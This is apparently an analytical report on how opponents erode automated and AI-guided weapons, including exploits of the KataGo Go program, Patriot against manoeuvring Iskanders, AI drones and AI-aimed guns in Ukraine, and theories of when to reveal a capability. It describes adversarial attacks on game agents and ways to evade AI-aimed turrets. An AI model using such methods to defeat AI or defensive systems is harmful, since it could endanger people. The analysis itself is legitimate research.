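Training against varied opponents makes an agent harder to exploit, but it may not be enough to protect it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of training agents for a two-player game. An agent trained with a single-player method was easier to exploit than almost all those trained with two-player methods, such as playing against a league of opponents. Yet an attacker trained against each frozen agent eventually won more than half its games. Searching for weaknesses is also becoming easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that finds situations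 in which a game-playing program blunders, without training an attacker.

Some programs now adjust to their opponents during play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that learned to exploit deliberately flawed players while remaining competitive against near-perfect ones. It has done this only in two very simplified forms of poker.

### Applying the results to war

KataGo's defeats show that a system can beat nearly everyone and still have a stable weakness. The same is probably true of military AI. Go should be an easy game to build a robust program for, because the rules never change and each player has a limited choice of moves. A target recogniser has to cope with weather, dirt and vehicles that were not in its training data, so its owner should expect it to have weaknesses that good test scores do not reveal.

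But a weakness does less damage in war if the opponent cannot trigger it at will. A Go player can put a stone on any legal point, while an army may be unable to show a drone the one view of a truck that fools it. One bad mistake can also lose a game of Go, whereas a drone fleet that overlooks trucks in one situation can still destroy them in others.

Finding a hidden weakness is much harder in war. People had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their attacker did. The attacker could lose any number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo without consequence. A battlefield opponent gets few trials, and people may die in the failed ones. Few air forces could accept 97 defeats for each win, as Dota players could. An opponent who only watches a system fight would probably miss a weakness as obscure as the ring.

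But if an opponent captures a working system, engineers can test it as freely as Wang and colleagues tested KataGo. Once they find a weakness, other people may be able to exploit it without repeating the search, as Pelrine did after reading game records. The engineers could teach truck drivers a simple drill that exploits the weakness, and it would work against every drone that uses the same model.

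Games with fixed rules also leave out some of an opponent's options. In war, an opponent can jam a radio link or block a road to remove choices that a system relied on in training. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a simple version of this on agents trained by self-play, mostly in small poker games. An attacker that chose which of the agent's actions to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a small game and 4.8 times in the largest. The agents did not recover with more training, and the attack also worked on agents it had not been designed for.

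The owner of a military system can also change it or stop using it. Researchers kept KataGo and the Generals.io program unchanged so they could measure them, but an army that sees its drones failing can ground them, return control to pilots or load a new model.

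## Air defences and drones in Ukraine and the Middle East

In a war, unlike in a game, the owner's ammunition, the opponent's weapons and the weather can all change in the same month, so a fall in a system's success rate usually has several possible causes. For each case, it helps to ask what the owner fielded, what changed, how fast, and whether the opponent's familiarity with the system caused the change.

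### Patriot and the Iskander in 2025

Patriot is the best-documented case, although it is not a machine-learning system. Its computer predicts where an incoming missile will be, and the battery launches an interceptor towards that point. The most capable version in Ukraine uses an interceptor that has to collide with the warhead (Associated Press, *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses*, 2026).

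A missile can make the prediction wrong by turning late. If it accelerates sideways at ten times the force of gravity for two seconds, it ends up about 200 metres off its original path. The interceptor can steer too, but it has only a few seconds to detect the turn and correct for it.

In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former officials, reported that Russia had probably modified its Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles to evade Ukrainian air defences. The missiles flew a normal path, then dived steeply or swerved near the end. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, even though Russia fired fewer of them. One Western official said that the falling rate was the first sign of the change, and that a pattern of unusual behaviour in the missiles' final phase emerged later. *Russia modified its missiles to evade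 Ukrainian air defence* (Balachuk, 2025) summarises the report.

If Russian engineers chose when the missile would turn by studying how Patriot had engaged earlier ones, this was erosion, and it took about a month. Russia was firing the missiles, so they had plenty to study. But an engineer who knew only that interceptors predict a missile's path would also make it swerve. The Iskander could apparently swerve years before it was used against Patriot in Ukraine. *Iskander*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes a 2019 article by a Russian engineering association that describes the missile's path as controlled and constantly changing.

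An American watchdog supports the idea that the missiles were manoeuvring. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to Congress on support for Ukraine, wrote that Ukrainian forces "struggled to consistently use Patriot" against ballistic missiles because of recent Russian improvements, including changes that let missiles alter their trajectory. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* traces this assessment to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The inspector general cited an attack on 28 June 2025, when Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles.

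The Financial Times account doesn't fit the dates well, because the inspector general was describing April to June. If the missiles were already manoeuvring then, Ukraine's interception rate rose to 37 per cent after the change before collapsing. Manoeuvring alone can't explain both the rise and the fall. Russia may have improved the missiles again in September, or something else may have pushed the rate up and then down.

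### Six good engagements

RUSI warns against treating a monthly interception rate as the chance of stopping any one missile. From June to the end of September 2025, Russia fired 179 Iskander and similar North Korean KN-23 missiles in 50 attacks, and Ukraine intercepted 67 of them, or 37 per cent. Ukraine tended to stop most of the missiles in an attack or none. It intercepted none in 36 of the attacks, while six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions. In one of those six, Ukraine shot down 17 of 27 missiles.

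Results this uneven can produce a very bad month by chance. Six good engagements in four months is an average of 1.5 a month. If they occur at random, about 22 per cent of months will have none. In the other attacks that summer, Ukraine intercepted at least 13 per cent of the missiles. If Russia fires 30 missiles in a month with no good engagement, Ukraine should stop about four at a 13 per cent rate, but about one time in four it will stop two or fewer, which is at most about 7 per cent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about one month in 20 as bad as September 2025, even if neither Patriot nor the missiles change. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for a month picked in advance, but a more plausible one for a month that attracted attention because it was so bad.

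RUSI's figures also fit poorly with those of the Financial Times. Both give 37 per cent, but RUSI gives it as the rate for the whole period from June to September. If September's rate was 6 per cent, the average for June to August must have been higher than 37 per cent. One of the two may have attached the figure to the wrong dates.

A longer series shows a slower decline. RUSI puts the interception rate in areas with Patriot protection at 15 per cent for 2024, after better results earlier in the war. Low rates may sometimes reflect gaps in coverage rather than Patriot misses, since Ukraine had only six batteries and Russia could fire at places none of them covered. But RUSI found that the rate fell even around Kyiv and Odesa, where Patriot launchers were known to be present. It concluded that the Iskander had probably become harder to stop, but was not sure why.

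### Steeper dives, decoys and salvos

One of three explanations RUSI considers for the improvement is a higher, steeper trajectory, which would bring the missile down faster and leave less time to react. The extra speed would also allow sharper turns, because the side force on a missile is proportional to ½ρv², where ρ is air density and v is the missile's speed. Doubling the speed at a given height therefore quadruples the force available for a turn.

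Sharper turns would reduce the missile's range, and some evidence fits this. In the months before RUSI wrote, Russia had been firing Iskanders at training sites mostly within 150 to 200 kilometres of territory it held, well below the missile's maximum range of about 500 kilometres. But the PAC-3 interceptor has hit much faster targets in tests, so sharper turns should affect it less than they affect the older PAC-2 interceptors that Ukraine also uses.

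Of the possible explanations, better decoys would depend most on Russia's familiarity with the PAC-3's radar. An Iskander can carry six small decoys in its base. The radar is good at telling decoys from warheads, so a decoy that fooled it would probably need to send back false signals designed around how the radar processes its returns. Russia could have learned something about that from earlier engagements or from wreckage. Better decoys would also fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper trajectory, which needs little or no new software. But RUSI found no concrete evidence of better decoys beyond those reports.

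RUSI rejects the explanation that Russia overwhelmed the defences mainly with larger and better coordinated salvos, because Ukraine had faced such salvos since the start of the war and seems to have done better when Russia fired more Iskanders at once. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* supports RUSI's view. It analyses launches from September 2022 to October 2024 and finds that a missile's type and speed predicted its chance of getting through much better than the number fired that day. The number mattered mainly in attacks of more than about 150 missiles and drones. However, the analysis ends before the reported changes to the Iskander, and it relies on Ukrainian military figures that lack exact launch times and places.

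Forces News' *Patriot-proof* argues that interception rates should rise over time because Patriot's algorithms let its owners tune it against a particular missile. This holds only while the missile stays the same. According to the Financial Times, Ukraine was sending engagement data to the Pentagon and manufacturers, but their updates often lagged behind Russia's changes.

### The shortage of interceptors in 2026

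Ukraine's defences as a whole improved during the winter. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) calculated that Ukraine stopped 88.1 per cent of Russian drones and missiles in January to March 2026, up from 81.2 per cent in the previous quarter. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports a similar rise between December and March. These rates mostly measure success against drones, which far outnumber missiles. In the largest attack of that quarter, Russia launched 1,066 drones and 34 missiles.

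Interception rates for ballistic missiles varied far more. Racurs' *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет* gives a rate of 17 per cent, apparently for May. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed 40 per cent for June, according to Radio Svoboda's *Міноборони: у червні українська ППО збила 40% балістики* (2026). Ukraine shot down seven Iskanders and KN-23s on the night of 27 August, which Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026) treats as the end of a gap in interceptions. The rate then fell again, to 7 per cent for October, according to Axe's *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (2026).

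| Period | Ballistic missiles fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| May 2026 (probably) | – | – | 17% |
| June 2026 | – | – | 40% |
| September to November 2026 | about 331 | 26 | 8% |

The rows come from different counts. The 2025 figures cover only Iskanders and KN-23s, while the last row includes 83 hypersonic missiles. That row comes from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), which combines official interception figures with a research group's estimate of launches over 83 days.

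A lack of interceptors is enough to explain the last row. Russia fired about four missiles a day, or 120 a month. President Zelensky said that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month, about a quarter of what it had received under President Biden. If every one had hit, Ukraine would have stopped 10 per cent of the missiles, and it stopped 8 per cent. Crews often fire two interceptors at one ballistic missile, which would have lowered the limit to 5 per cent, so Ukraine was probably using older stocks or firing only one interceptor at each missile. Zelensky had good reason to stress the shortage while asking for more, but his figure would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion.

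The US Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) also reported that between April and June Ukraine was stopping most drones and cruise missiles but lacked interceptors for ballistic missiles. The war with Iran had used up many of these interceptors. The US spent up to 61% of its Patriot arsenal in 39 days, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Euromaidan Press. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that in the autumn the Pentagon was also holding up deliveries of about 60 interceptors, some of which European countries had already paid for.

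Very little of this is erosion. The Associated Press notes that Russia forced Ukraine to ration interceptors by mixing ballistic missiles with drones and decoys. Russia may also have worked out which mixtures used up the most interceptors. But the war with Iran and the delays in Washington were not caused by Russia's familiarity with Patriot.

The 40 per cent interception rate claimed for June 2026 also counts against the idea that Russia had made its missiles immune to Patriot in 2025. Ukraine could apparently still match its best months of 2025 when it had interceptors in the right places, perhaps helped by software updates. The number of hits per interceptor fired would distinguish late manoeuvres from an interceptor shortage much better than the share of missiles stopped, because manoeuvres should reduce it while a shortage should leave it about the same. Ukraine does not appear to publish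 that number.

### Iranian missiles against Israel

Israel's defences against ballistic missiles are also highly automated. Computers predict where each missile will land, so crews can save interceptors by ignoring missiles heading for open ground. During the 12-day war in June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, and the Israeli military said it intercepted about 86 per cent of those it tried to stop.

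The share of Iran's missiles that got through appears to have risen during the war. The Wall Street Journal, using figures from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, reported that about 8 per cent got past the defences in the first half of the war and 16 per cent in the second half. On 22 June, ten out of 27 got through. Over the same period, Iran started using more advanced missiles, launched them from deeper inside the country, and varied the timing and targets of its attacks.

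One salvo accounts for much of the rise in the share of missiles that got through. Iran had fired about 400 missiles by 18 June, and it fired about 150 more in the rest of the war. At the reported rates of 8 and 16 per cent, roughly 32 got through in the first period and 24 in the second. If each missile had an independent chance of getting through, a difference in rates that large would be very unlikely to arise by luck. But ten of the 24 came from the salvo of 22 June. Without that salvo, the rate for the second period is 14 in 123, or 11 per cent, which is not far above the 8 per cent of the first.

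If Iran did improve, its commanders may have learned from watching the defences. They had also attacked Israel in April and October 2024, so they had more than 12 days of experience. But other causes could also explain the rise. Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers in western Iran, which left Iran more dependent on longer-range missiles that were fired from further east and come down faster. Iran may have kept its best missiles until later for reasons unrelated to how the defences behaved. Israel was also reportedly running low on its long-range Arrow interceptors, and a commander who is saving interceptors lets more missiles through.

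On 19 June Iran fired at least one missile with a cluster warhead. According to the Israeli military, the warhead opened about seven kilometres up and scattered some 20 small bombs over a wide area. An interceptor has to hit such a missile before the warhead opens. The tactic works against any defence that engages targets close to the ground, so Iran did not need to study Israel's software to see the benefit.

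Hits in the 2026 war are even harder to interpret. The US stock of Patriot interceptors fell by at least 65 per cent from its prewar level, according to an Associated Press analysis, although the Pentagon said it still had a deep arsenal. When defenders use up interceptors that quickly, more missiles can get through late in the war even if the attacker does not change its tactics. Evidence that familiarity with the defences helped Iran would have to come from comparing salvos that met similar defences with similar interceptor stocks, or from Iranian planning documents.

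### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that AI guidance over the last stretch of flight raised a small attack drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need an average of about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

The size of that gain depends heavily on what is counted. Jakub Jajcay, a former soldier who served with a drone team in Ukraine, calculated that about 43 per cent of the team's hand-steered drones hit their target. When he included missions that the team called off, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. Measuring AI-guided drones only from when their software locks on, but hand-steered drones from when the crew receives an order, will make the AI-guided drones look much better.

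Neither army appears to have published monthly hit rates for a single guidance model, which would be needed to test whether the model becomes less effective over time. A model with a hit rate of 75 per cent when new could still have that rate six months later, or it could have fallen to 20 per cent.

The known Russian responses mostly work against drones of every kind. Russian forces have hung nets over roads, and their drone units have increasingly hunted Ukrainian drone crews and their supplies, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment in the inspector general's report for January to March 2026. Killing a crew works however good the drone's guidance software is, and requires no understanding of that software. Russian engineers may already have learned something about the drones' AI models from captured drones, but no public evidence links a particular Russian countermeasure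 to that knowledge.

Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's attack on four Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, gave Russia no chance to learn beforehand. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to the bases. Pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile networks, and AI helped with targeting and navigation when the signal lagged. Ukraine said it had hit more than 40 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, while the Defense Intelligence Agency counted at least ten destroyed bombers, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. A repeat would be harder, because Russia can search trucks near its bases and switch off mobile networks. Russia can take both precautions using what it learned about the plan, without knowing how the drones recognise an aircraft.

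### Russian long-range drones and Kyiv's AI-aimed guns

Ukraine's jammers, which drown out satellite navigation signals, have lost some of their effect on Russian long-range drones. Russia has responded to the jamming by fitting its Geran drones with navigation that uses stored terrain images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). Russia's experience of the jamming is a convincing explanation for this response, since Russia could see that its drones were losing their way and replaced the part that the jammers were attacking.

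Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, said in December 2026 that electronic warfare cannot shoot Russian drones down or redirect them. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that drones knocked off course by electronic warfare over the city now strike wherever they happen to be. So even when jamming works and protects a power station, it now puts the surrounding streets at risk.

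Other Russian changes have had less effect than one might expect. In July 2025 Russia began sending drones and missiles around Kyiv at different heights before they turned towards the city from all sides. This did not significantly increase the number that got through, according to press reports cited by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. The inspector general's figures for four mass drone raids also show that one or two raids can wrongly suggest that Russia has found a way through. In two raids at the end of May 2025, 19 and 18 per cent of the drones evaded the defences, but only about 0.2 per cent (one of 447) did so on 28 June and about 2 per cent (17 of 728) on 9 July.

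By 2026 Russia was also sending jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to catch than the propeller-driven models. In October Ukraine said that it had begun shooting them down with machine guns that AI aims using a camera. Ayobami (2026), in *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, reports that Ukraine had installed 12 of these turrets in Kyiv, some of them on bridges, and that the drones they had shot down included the Geran-5, one of the larger jet-powered types. An air force spokesman said that the turrets were not a "panacea", that their range was a little over one kilometre, and that they needed favourable conditions and a suitable angle of approach.

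Russia can already use that description to work out how to avoid the turrets. Twelve turrets with a range of one kilometre cover at most 38 square kilometres, or about 5 per cent of Kyiv. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour crosses the widest part of a turret's range in 14 seconds. Russian planners who locate the turrets can send drones around them, and turrets on bridges are hard to hide. The turrets would then shoot down fewer drones, even if Russia had learned nothing about how the AI identifies a drone or aims. Ukraine could respond by moving the turrets. Turrets that drones avoid would also be useful if they protected the bridges or pushed drones towards other defences.

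Ukraine has not given a hit rate for the turrets, so outsiders would find it hard to measure a later decline. To exploit the AI itself, Russia might paint its drones to blend into the night sky or make them swerve just as the software settles its aim. Iskander missiles reportedly used a similar manoeuvre against Patriot.

### Guided shells under jamming

The clearest measured decline in a weapon's effectiveness in Ukraine is that of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that contains no AI and uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. In written testimony to Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that Excalibur hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent after six weeks, because Russia had adapted its electronic warfare.

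The Washington Post later reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments in which accuracy fell to a similar level, below 10 per cent, but more slowly, over several months of 2023. Jammers probably reached different parts of the front at different times, so accuracy could have collapsed within weeks for a unit facing a newly arrived jammer while the army's average fell more gradually.

Russia needed to learn very little to jam the Excalibur shell. The manufacturer advertises that the shell uses GPS, and GPS signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out. Russia also had jammers before the first Excalibur arrived. Once the shells were in use, it learned where they were doing damage and perhaps which jammer settings worked best. Only part of the shell's loss of effectiveness is therefore erosion, since any GPS-guided weapon in the same place would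 have suffered some of it.

Excalibur is a poor guide to how fast AI systems will lose effectiveness, because the shell depended on one outside signal that an opponent could block without knowing anything else about the shell. A drone that recognises a truck through its own camera needs no outside signal for its last few hundred metres, so an opponent has to change what the camera sees or physically stop the drone. An AI system that relies on a radio link or satellite navigation for part of its mission could still fail as fast as the shell did.

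### Comparing the cases

Only two of the seven cases in the table clearly involve machine learning, and neither has published figures from before and after an opponent adapted. The Geran's camera navigation could be a third, but software can match images with or without a trained model, and the system that became less effective there was a jammer. Every measured decline comes from weapons that engineers programmed by hand. The wartime record therefore supports the idea that opponents adapt to automated weapons, sometimes within weeks, but it contains almost no evidence of how fast a trained model loses its effect. The ratings in the last column are judgements about whether the opponent's familiarity caused the change.

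| Case | Machine learning | Speed of change | Size of effect | Evidence for familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot against Iskander, 2025 | No | One month in press reports, over a year in RUSI's data | Interceptions fell from 37% to 6% | Weak to moderate |
| Patriot in autumn 2026 | No | About three months | Interceptions fell from 40% to 8% | Very weak, since a shortage explains it |
| Israeli defences against Iran, June 2025 | Not known to be central | Under two weeks | Missiles getting through rose from 8% to 16% | Weak |
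| Excalibur shells under jamming | No | Six weeks to several months | Hits fell from 70% to 6% | Moderate |
| Ukrainian jamming of Geran drones | No, though possibly in the drones | Unclear | No published figure | Fairly strong |
| AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine | Yes | No figures over time | No measured decline from an estimated 70–80% | Weak |
| AI-aimed guns in Kyiv | Yes | In use only since autumn 2026 | No published figure | None yet |

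## Using a capability now or saving it for later

A military that expects a new AI system to stay effective for only weeks, as the Excalibur shell reportedly did, may prefer to hide it until a battle in which those weeks matter most. But the system is of no use while it is hidden, and it can become outdated before anyone uses it.

### A formula for when to stop waiting

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev gave a formula for deciding whether to use a capability now or save it for later. They designed it for cyber exploits, which are ways into an enemy's computers that the enemy does not know about, so applying it to AI goes beyond its original purpose. The idea comes from Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), which applied it to double agents, cracked codes and new weapons.

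Each year the owner sees the stakes, s, which are what it would gain by using the capability that year. It knows how often different stakes come up, but not when. It therefore sets a threshold, T, and uses the capability whenever s is at least T. Three other numbers matter:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if the owner uses it now. (This has nothing to do with stealth aircraft.)
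- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it unused.
- The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.

Let V be the value of having the capability at the start of a year, before the owner knows the stakes, and G(T) the average gain in the years when it uses the capability. With probability Pr(s ≥ T) the owner gains G(T) and has a chance S of still having something worth V next year. Otherwise it gains nothing now and has a chance P of still having it. So

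V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

Moving the terms in V to one side gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the capability on two-thirds of rolls and gains 4.5 on average each time, so V = 3/(0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77. No other threshold gives a higher V.

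| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain when used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

Thresholds of 2 and 3 are almost equally good because a roll of 2 is only slightly less than the loss from using the capability. Use lowers the capability's chance of surviving the year from P to S, which reduces its expected future value to the owner by w(P − S)V, or about 2.08. A roll of 3 is enough to justify that loss. If S and P were equal, use would not reduce that value, and the owner would have no reason to wait.

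In this example, too much patience is a worse mistake than too little. An owner who uses the capability every year loses about 5 per cent of its possible value, while one who waits for a 6 loses about half.

Waiting is more valuable when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as they do in international politics. Axelrod and Iliev suggest modeling this with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If the other numbers stay the same, the best threshold is 8, which gives a value of 20.3, compared with 16.4 for using the capability every year.

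### How long an unused system stays good

Suppose a jammer has a special mode that is worth 100 in a year of war and 1 in an ordinary year of patrols and border incidents. War occurs in one year in 20, the mode has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a year of use, and w is again 0.9. If the unused mode has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, saving it for war is worth 30.3 and using it every year is worth 10.8. If the unused mode's annual chance of survival is only 60 per cent, both policies are worth about 10.8. The decision depends heavily on persistence, which is hard to estimate for an AI system.

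There is at least some data on the persistence of software flaws. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws found in two web browsers. Such a flaw would have a persistence close to 1. They add that a growing market for flaws lowers persistence, because more people are looking for them.

An image recogniser can lose its value even if it is never used. A spy may steal it, or the opponent may buy new trucks that look different from the ones in the recogniser's training data. The opponent may also have prepared a countermeasure that works on recognisers in general, as the attackers did in the RAND experiment, where they needed no knowledge of the classifier.

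Axelrod and Iliev apply their reasoning to Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The worm depended on four unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers had made it very hard to notice, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, and all three factors favoured using it at once, as its owners apparently did.

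Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports and could probably have kept that power for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a bigger crisis. They may be right, but only if a bigger crisis would have come before other countries diversified anyway.

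The formula simplifies the problem in ways that matter for AI. In the formula, a capability either works or doesn't, whereas a real recogniser may get gradually worse and its owner can retrain it. The formula also treats the stakes in one year as independent of the stakes in the next. In a real war, high stakes this month make high stakes next month likely, so losing the capability early in the war does more harm than the formula implies. Finally, the opponent in the formula makes no decisions, although its response is the reason for hiding the system.

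### When each use tells the opponent something

Game theorists have studied a version of the problem in which the opponent watches and responds. This research began in the early 1960s with reports by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015).

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains the theory with small examples, one of which can be applied to drones. Suppose the owner's drones recognise trucks only in open fields (state A) or only in woods (state B). The owner knows which state is true, but the opponent thinks each is equally likely. In every round, the owner chooses which of the two places to attack while the opponent chooses which to cover with nets. Both then see what the other chose. The table shows what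 the owner wins.

| | Opponent nets the woods (left) | Opponent nets the fields (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner attacks the fields (top) | 1 in state A, 0 in state B | 0 |
| Owner attacks the woods (bottom) | 0 | 0 in state A, 1 in state B |

An owner that uses its knowledge of the state attacks the fields in state A and the woods in state B. In the first round the opponent can only guess, so the owner wins 1/2 on average. But the owner's choice reveals the state, so the opponent can put its nets in the right place in every later round, and the owner wins 0 in each.

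The owner could instead ignore its knowledge and toss a coin each round to decide where to attack. It would attack the place without nets half the time, and its drones work there half the time, so it would win 1/4 on average. Its choices reveal nothing, so this average stays the same every round. Over ten rounds it would win 2.5, compared with 0.5 for exploiting its knowledge at once. If it knows that the tenth round is the last, it can toss the coin for nine rounds and exploit its knowledge in the tenth, for a total of 2.75.

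Using a capability openly is sometimes better than hiding it, as another of Renault's examples shows. Suppose the owner has a jammer that protects convoys on either the northern road or the southern one, and the opponent chooses which road to ambush. The owner loses 1 if a convoy meets an ambush on the unprotected road, and nothing otherwise. If the owner always uses the protected road, the opponent soon learns which one it is but can't exploit that knowledge, so the owner loses nothing in any round. If the owner hid its knowledge by choosing roads at random, it would lose an average of 1/4 per round.

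Aumann and Maschler found a general rule that covers both cases. Let p be the probability the opponent assigns to state A, and let u(p) be the owner's average winnings per round if it ignores what it knows. Then u(p) = p(1 − p) in the drone example and u(p) = −p(1 − p) in the convoy example.

The owner can move the opponent's belief up or down from p by letting its choices depend on the state, but the possible new beliefs must average out to p. For example, it can move a belief of 1/2 to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability and then win the average of u(1/4) and u(3/4). On a graph of u, this average is the height at 1/2 of the straight line joining the points at 1/4 and 3/4. The most the owner can win per round in the long run is cav u(p), the height at p of the lowest concave curve that never falls below u.

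The drone curve is a hump, so every line joining two points on it runs below the curve, and the owner should reveal nothing. The convoy curve sags in the middle, so the line joining its ends, at a height of 0, lies above the curve, and the owner should reveal everything.

Sometimes the owner should reveal only part of what it knows. In a third example from Renault, the owner wins 0 in the long run whether it hides everything or reveals everything. It can win 1 a round by choosing a row once, picking the top row with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and then playing that row in every round. An opponent who sees the top row becomes 75 per cent sure of state A, but is still too uncertain to stop the owner from winning.

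Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) includes a case in which the hidden state can change over time and the owner should start revealing information once the opponent's belief reaches a certain point. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the opponent with a series of players who each stay only briefly. The informed side can then do better than in the standard game, provided the opponents see its actions imperfectly. Similarly, a commander about to rotate home may have little reason to lose drones learning something only a successor could use.

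The theory applies only partly to war because it averages payoffs over endless rounds. A disastrous first week has no effect on that average, but a real war may be over by then. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) show that the informed side can secure the same cav u(p) under a wider range of payoffs, but these also depend only on the long run.

The other assumption is that the opponent sees the owner's choices but not the results. In the drone example, an opponent who could see which attacks succeeded would learn the state from any attack on the place without nets, because such an attack succeeds in one state and fails in the other. If both sides chose at random, the owner would attack the place without nets in half the rounds. The owner would then win 1/4 a round for an average of two rounds, or 1/2 in total, no better than exploiting its knowledge at once.

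Opponents usually see what a drone has hit, so the owner of an attack drone may gain very little by using random behaviour to hide knowledge. The theory fits surveillance better, because an opponent can see where a drone flies but not what its software recognises.

### Reserve modes in radar

Armed forces apply the same reasoning with reserve modes. A radar's owner can keep some frequencies or pulse patterns out of the enemy's signal libraries by never transmitting them in peacetime where the enemy might be listening. When war starts and crews switch to the reserved signals, the enemy's equipment may fail to identify the radar or to jam it effectively. Armed forces also keep reserve modes for radios, navigation aids, weapons and jammers.

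A change in how a system operates can be more effective after an ordinary peacetime routine. Axelrod lists sudden changes in standard operating procedures as a resource for surprise, and warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent's behavior just when the stakes become large. An air force that has recorded a radar's signals for ten years may trust those recordings too much to prepare for different signals.

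For an AI system, the reserve could be a second set of weights or a different firing threshold. It would be much cheaper than a spare radar, because the owner can copy software on to every drone the night before an attack. It would also be harder to discover in advance. The radar parts captured at Bruneval showed which frequencies a Würzburg could use, but a captured drone reveals nothing about a model its owner has not yet installed. Once the attack begins, however, every drone that crashes carries the new model. A reserve model for attack drones therefore has fairly high persistence and low stealth, both of which raise the threshold for using it in Axelrod and Iliev's formula.

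Adaptive jammers may shorten the useful life of a radar's reserve mode, because they depend less on a library of known signals. Outsiders can't easily judge by how much, because armed forces keep both the modes and the results secret. The Second World War offers better evidence about holding a capability back.

### Britain's delay in using Window

Britain had Window, the foil strips that created false radar echoes, working more than a year before using it. Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, recalls putting the idea to a research committee in 1937. Nobody tested it until early 1942, when secret trials succeeded. Bomber Command wanted to use it at once to protect its aircraft. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep it secret until it had found a countermeasure, because German bombers could use the same strips to blind British radar.

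On 22 June 1943 Churchill called in the heads of both commands to settle the matter. By then the German bomber force was in decline, and British experts expected Window to cut bomber losses by more than a third. The meeting agreed to use it as soon as the Germans could no longer harm operations in Sicily by copying it. The RAF first dropped the strips over Hamburg on 24 July.

Britain worried more that Germany would copy Window than that Window would stop working. If Germany had copied it, Britain could have lost more than it gained, even with Window still working perfectly against German radar. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the fear of copying reduced the gain from using it.

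Germany already knew the technique. A German technician had proposed something similar, and Göring had impounded the papers and banned any mention of it. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* confirms that the Germans held back from using it for the same reason as the British. British secrecy therefore protected much less than Fighter Command had supposed.

Accounts differ on how long Window worked. Churchill writes that bomber losses fell by nearly half for some months and never returned to their earlier level. *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, a study by the RAF officer O'Dell, agrees that Window paralysed the German system for controlling night fighters but describes the fall in losses as brief. Germany overhauled its defences, and British losses reached unprecedented levels in early 1944.

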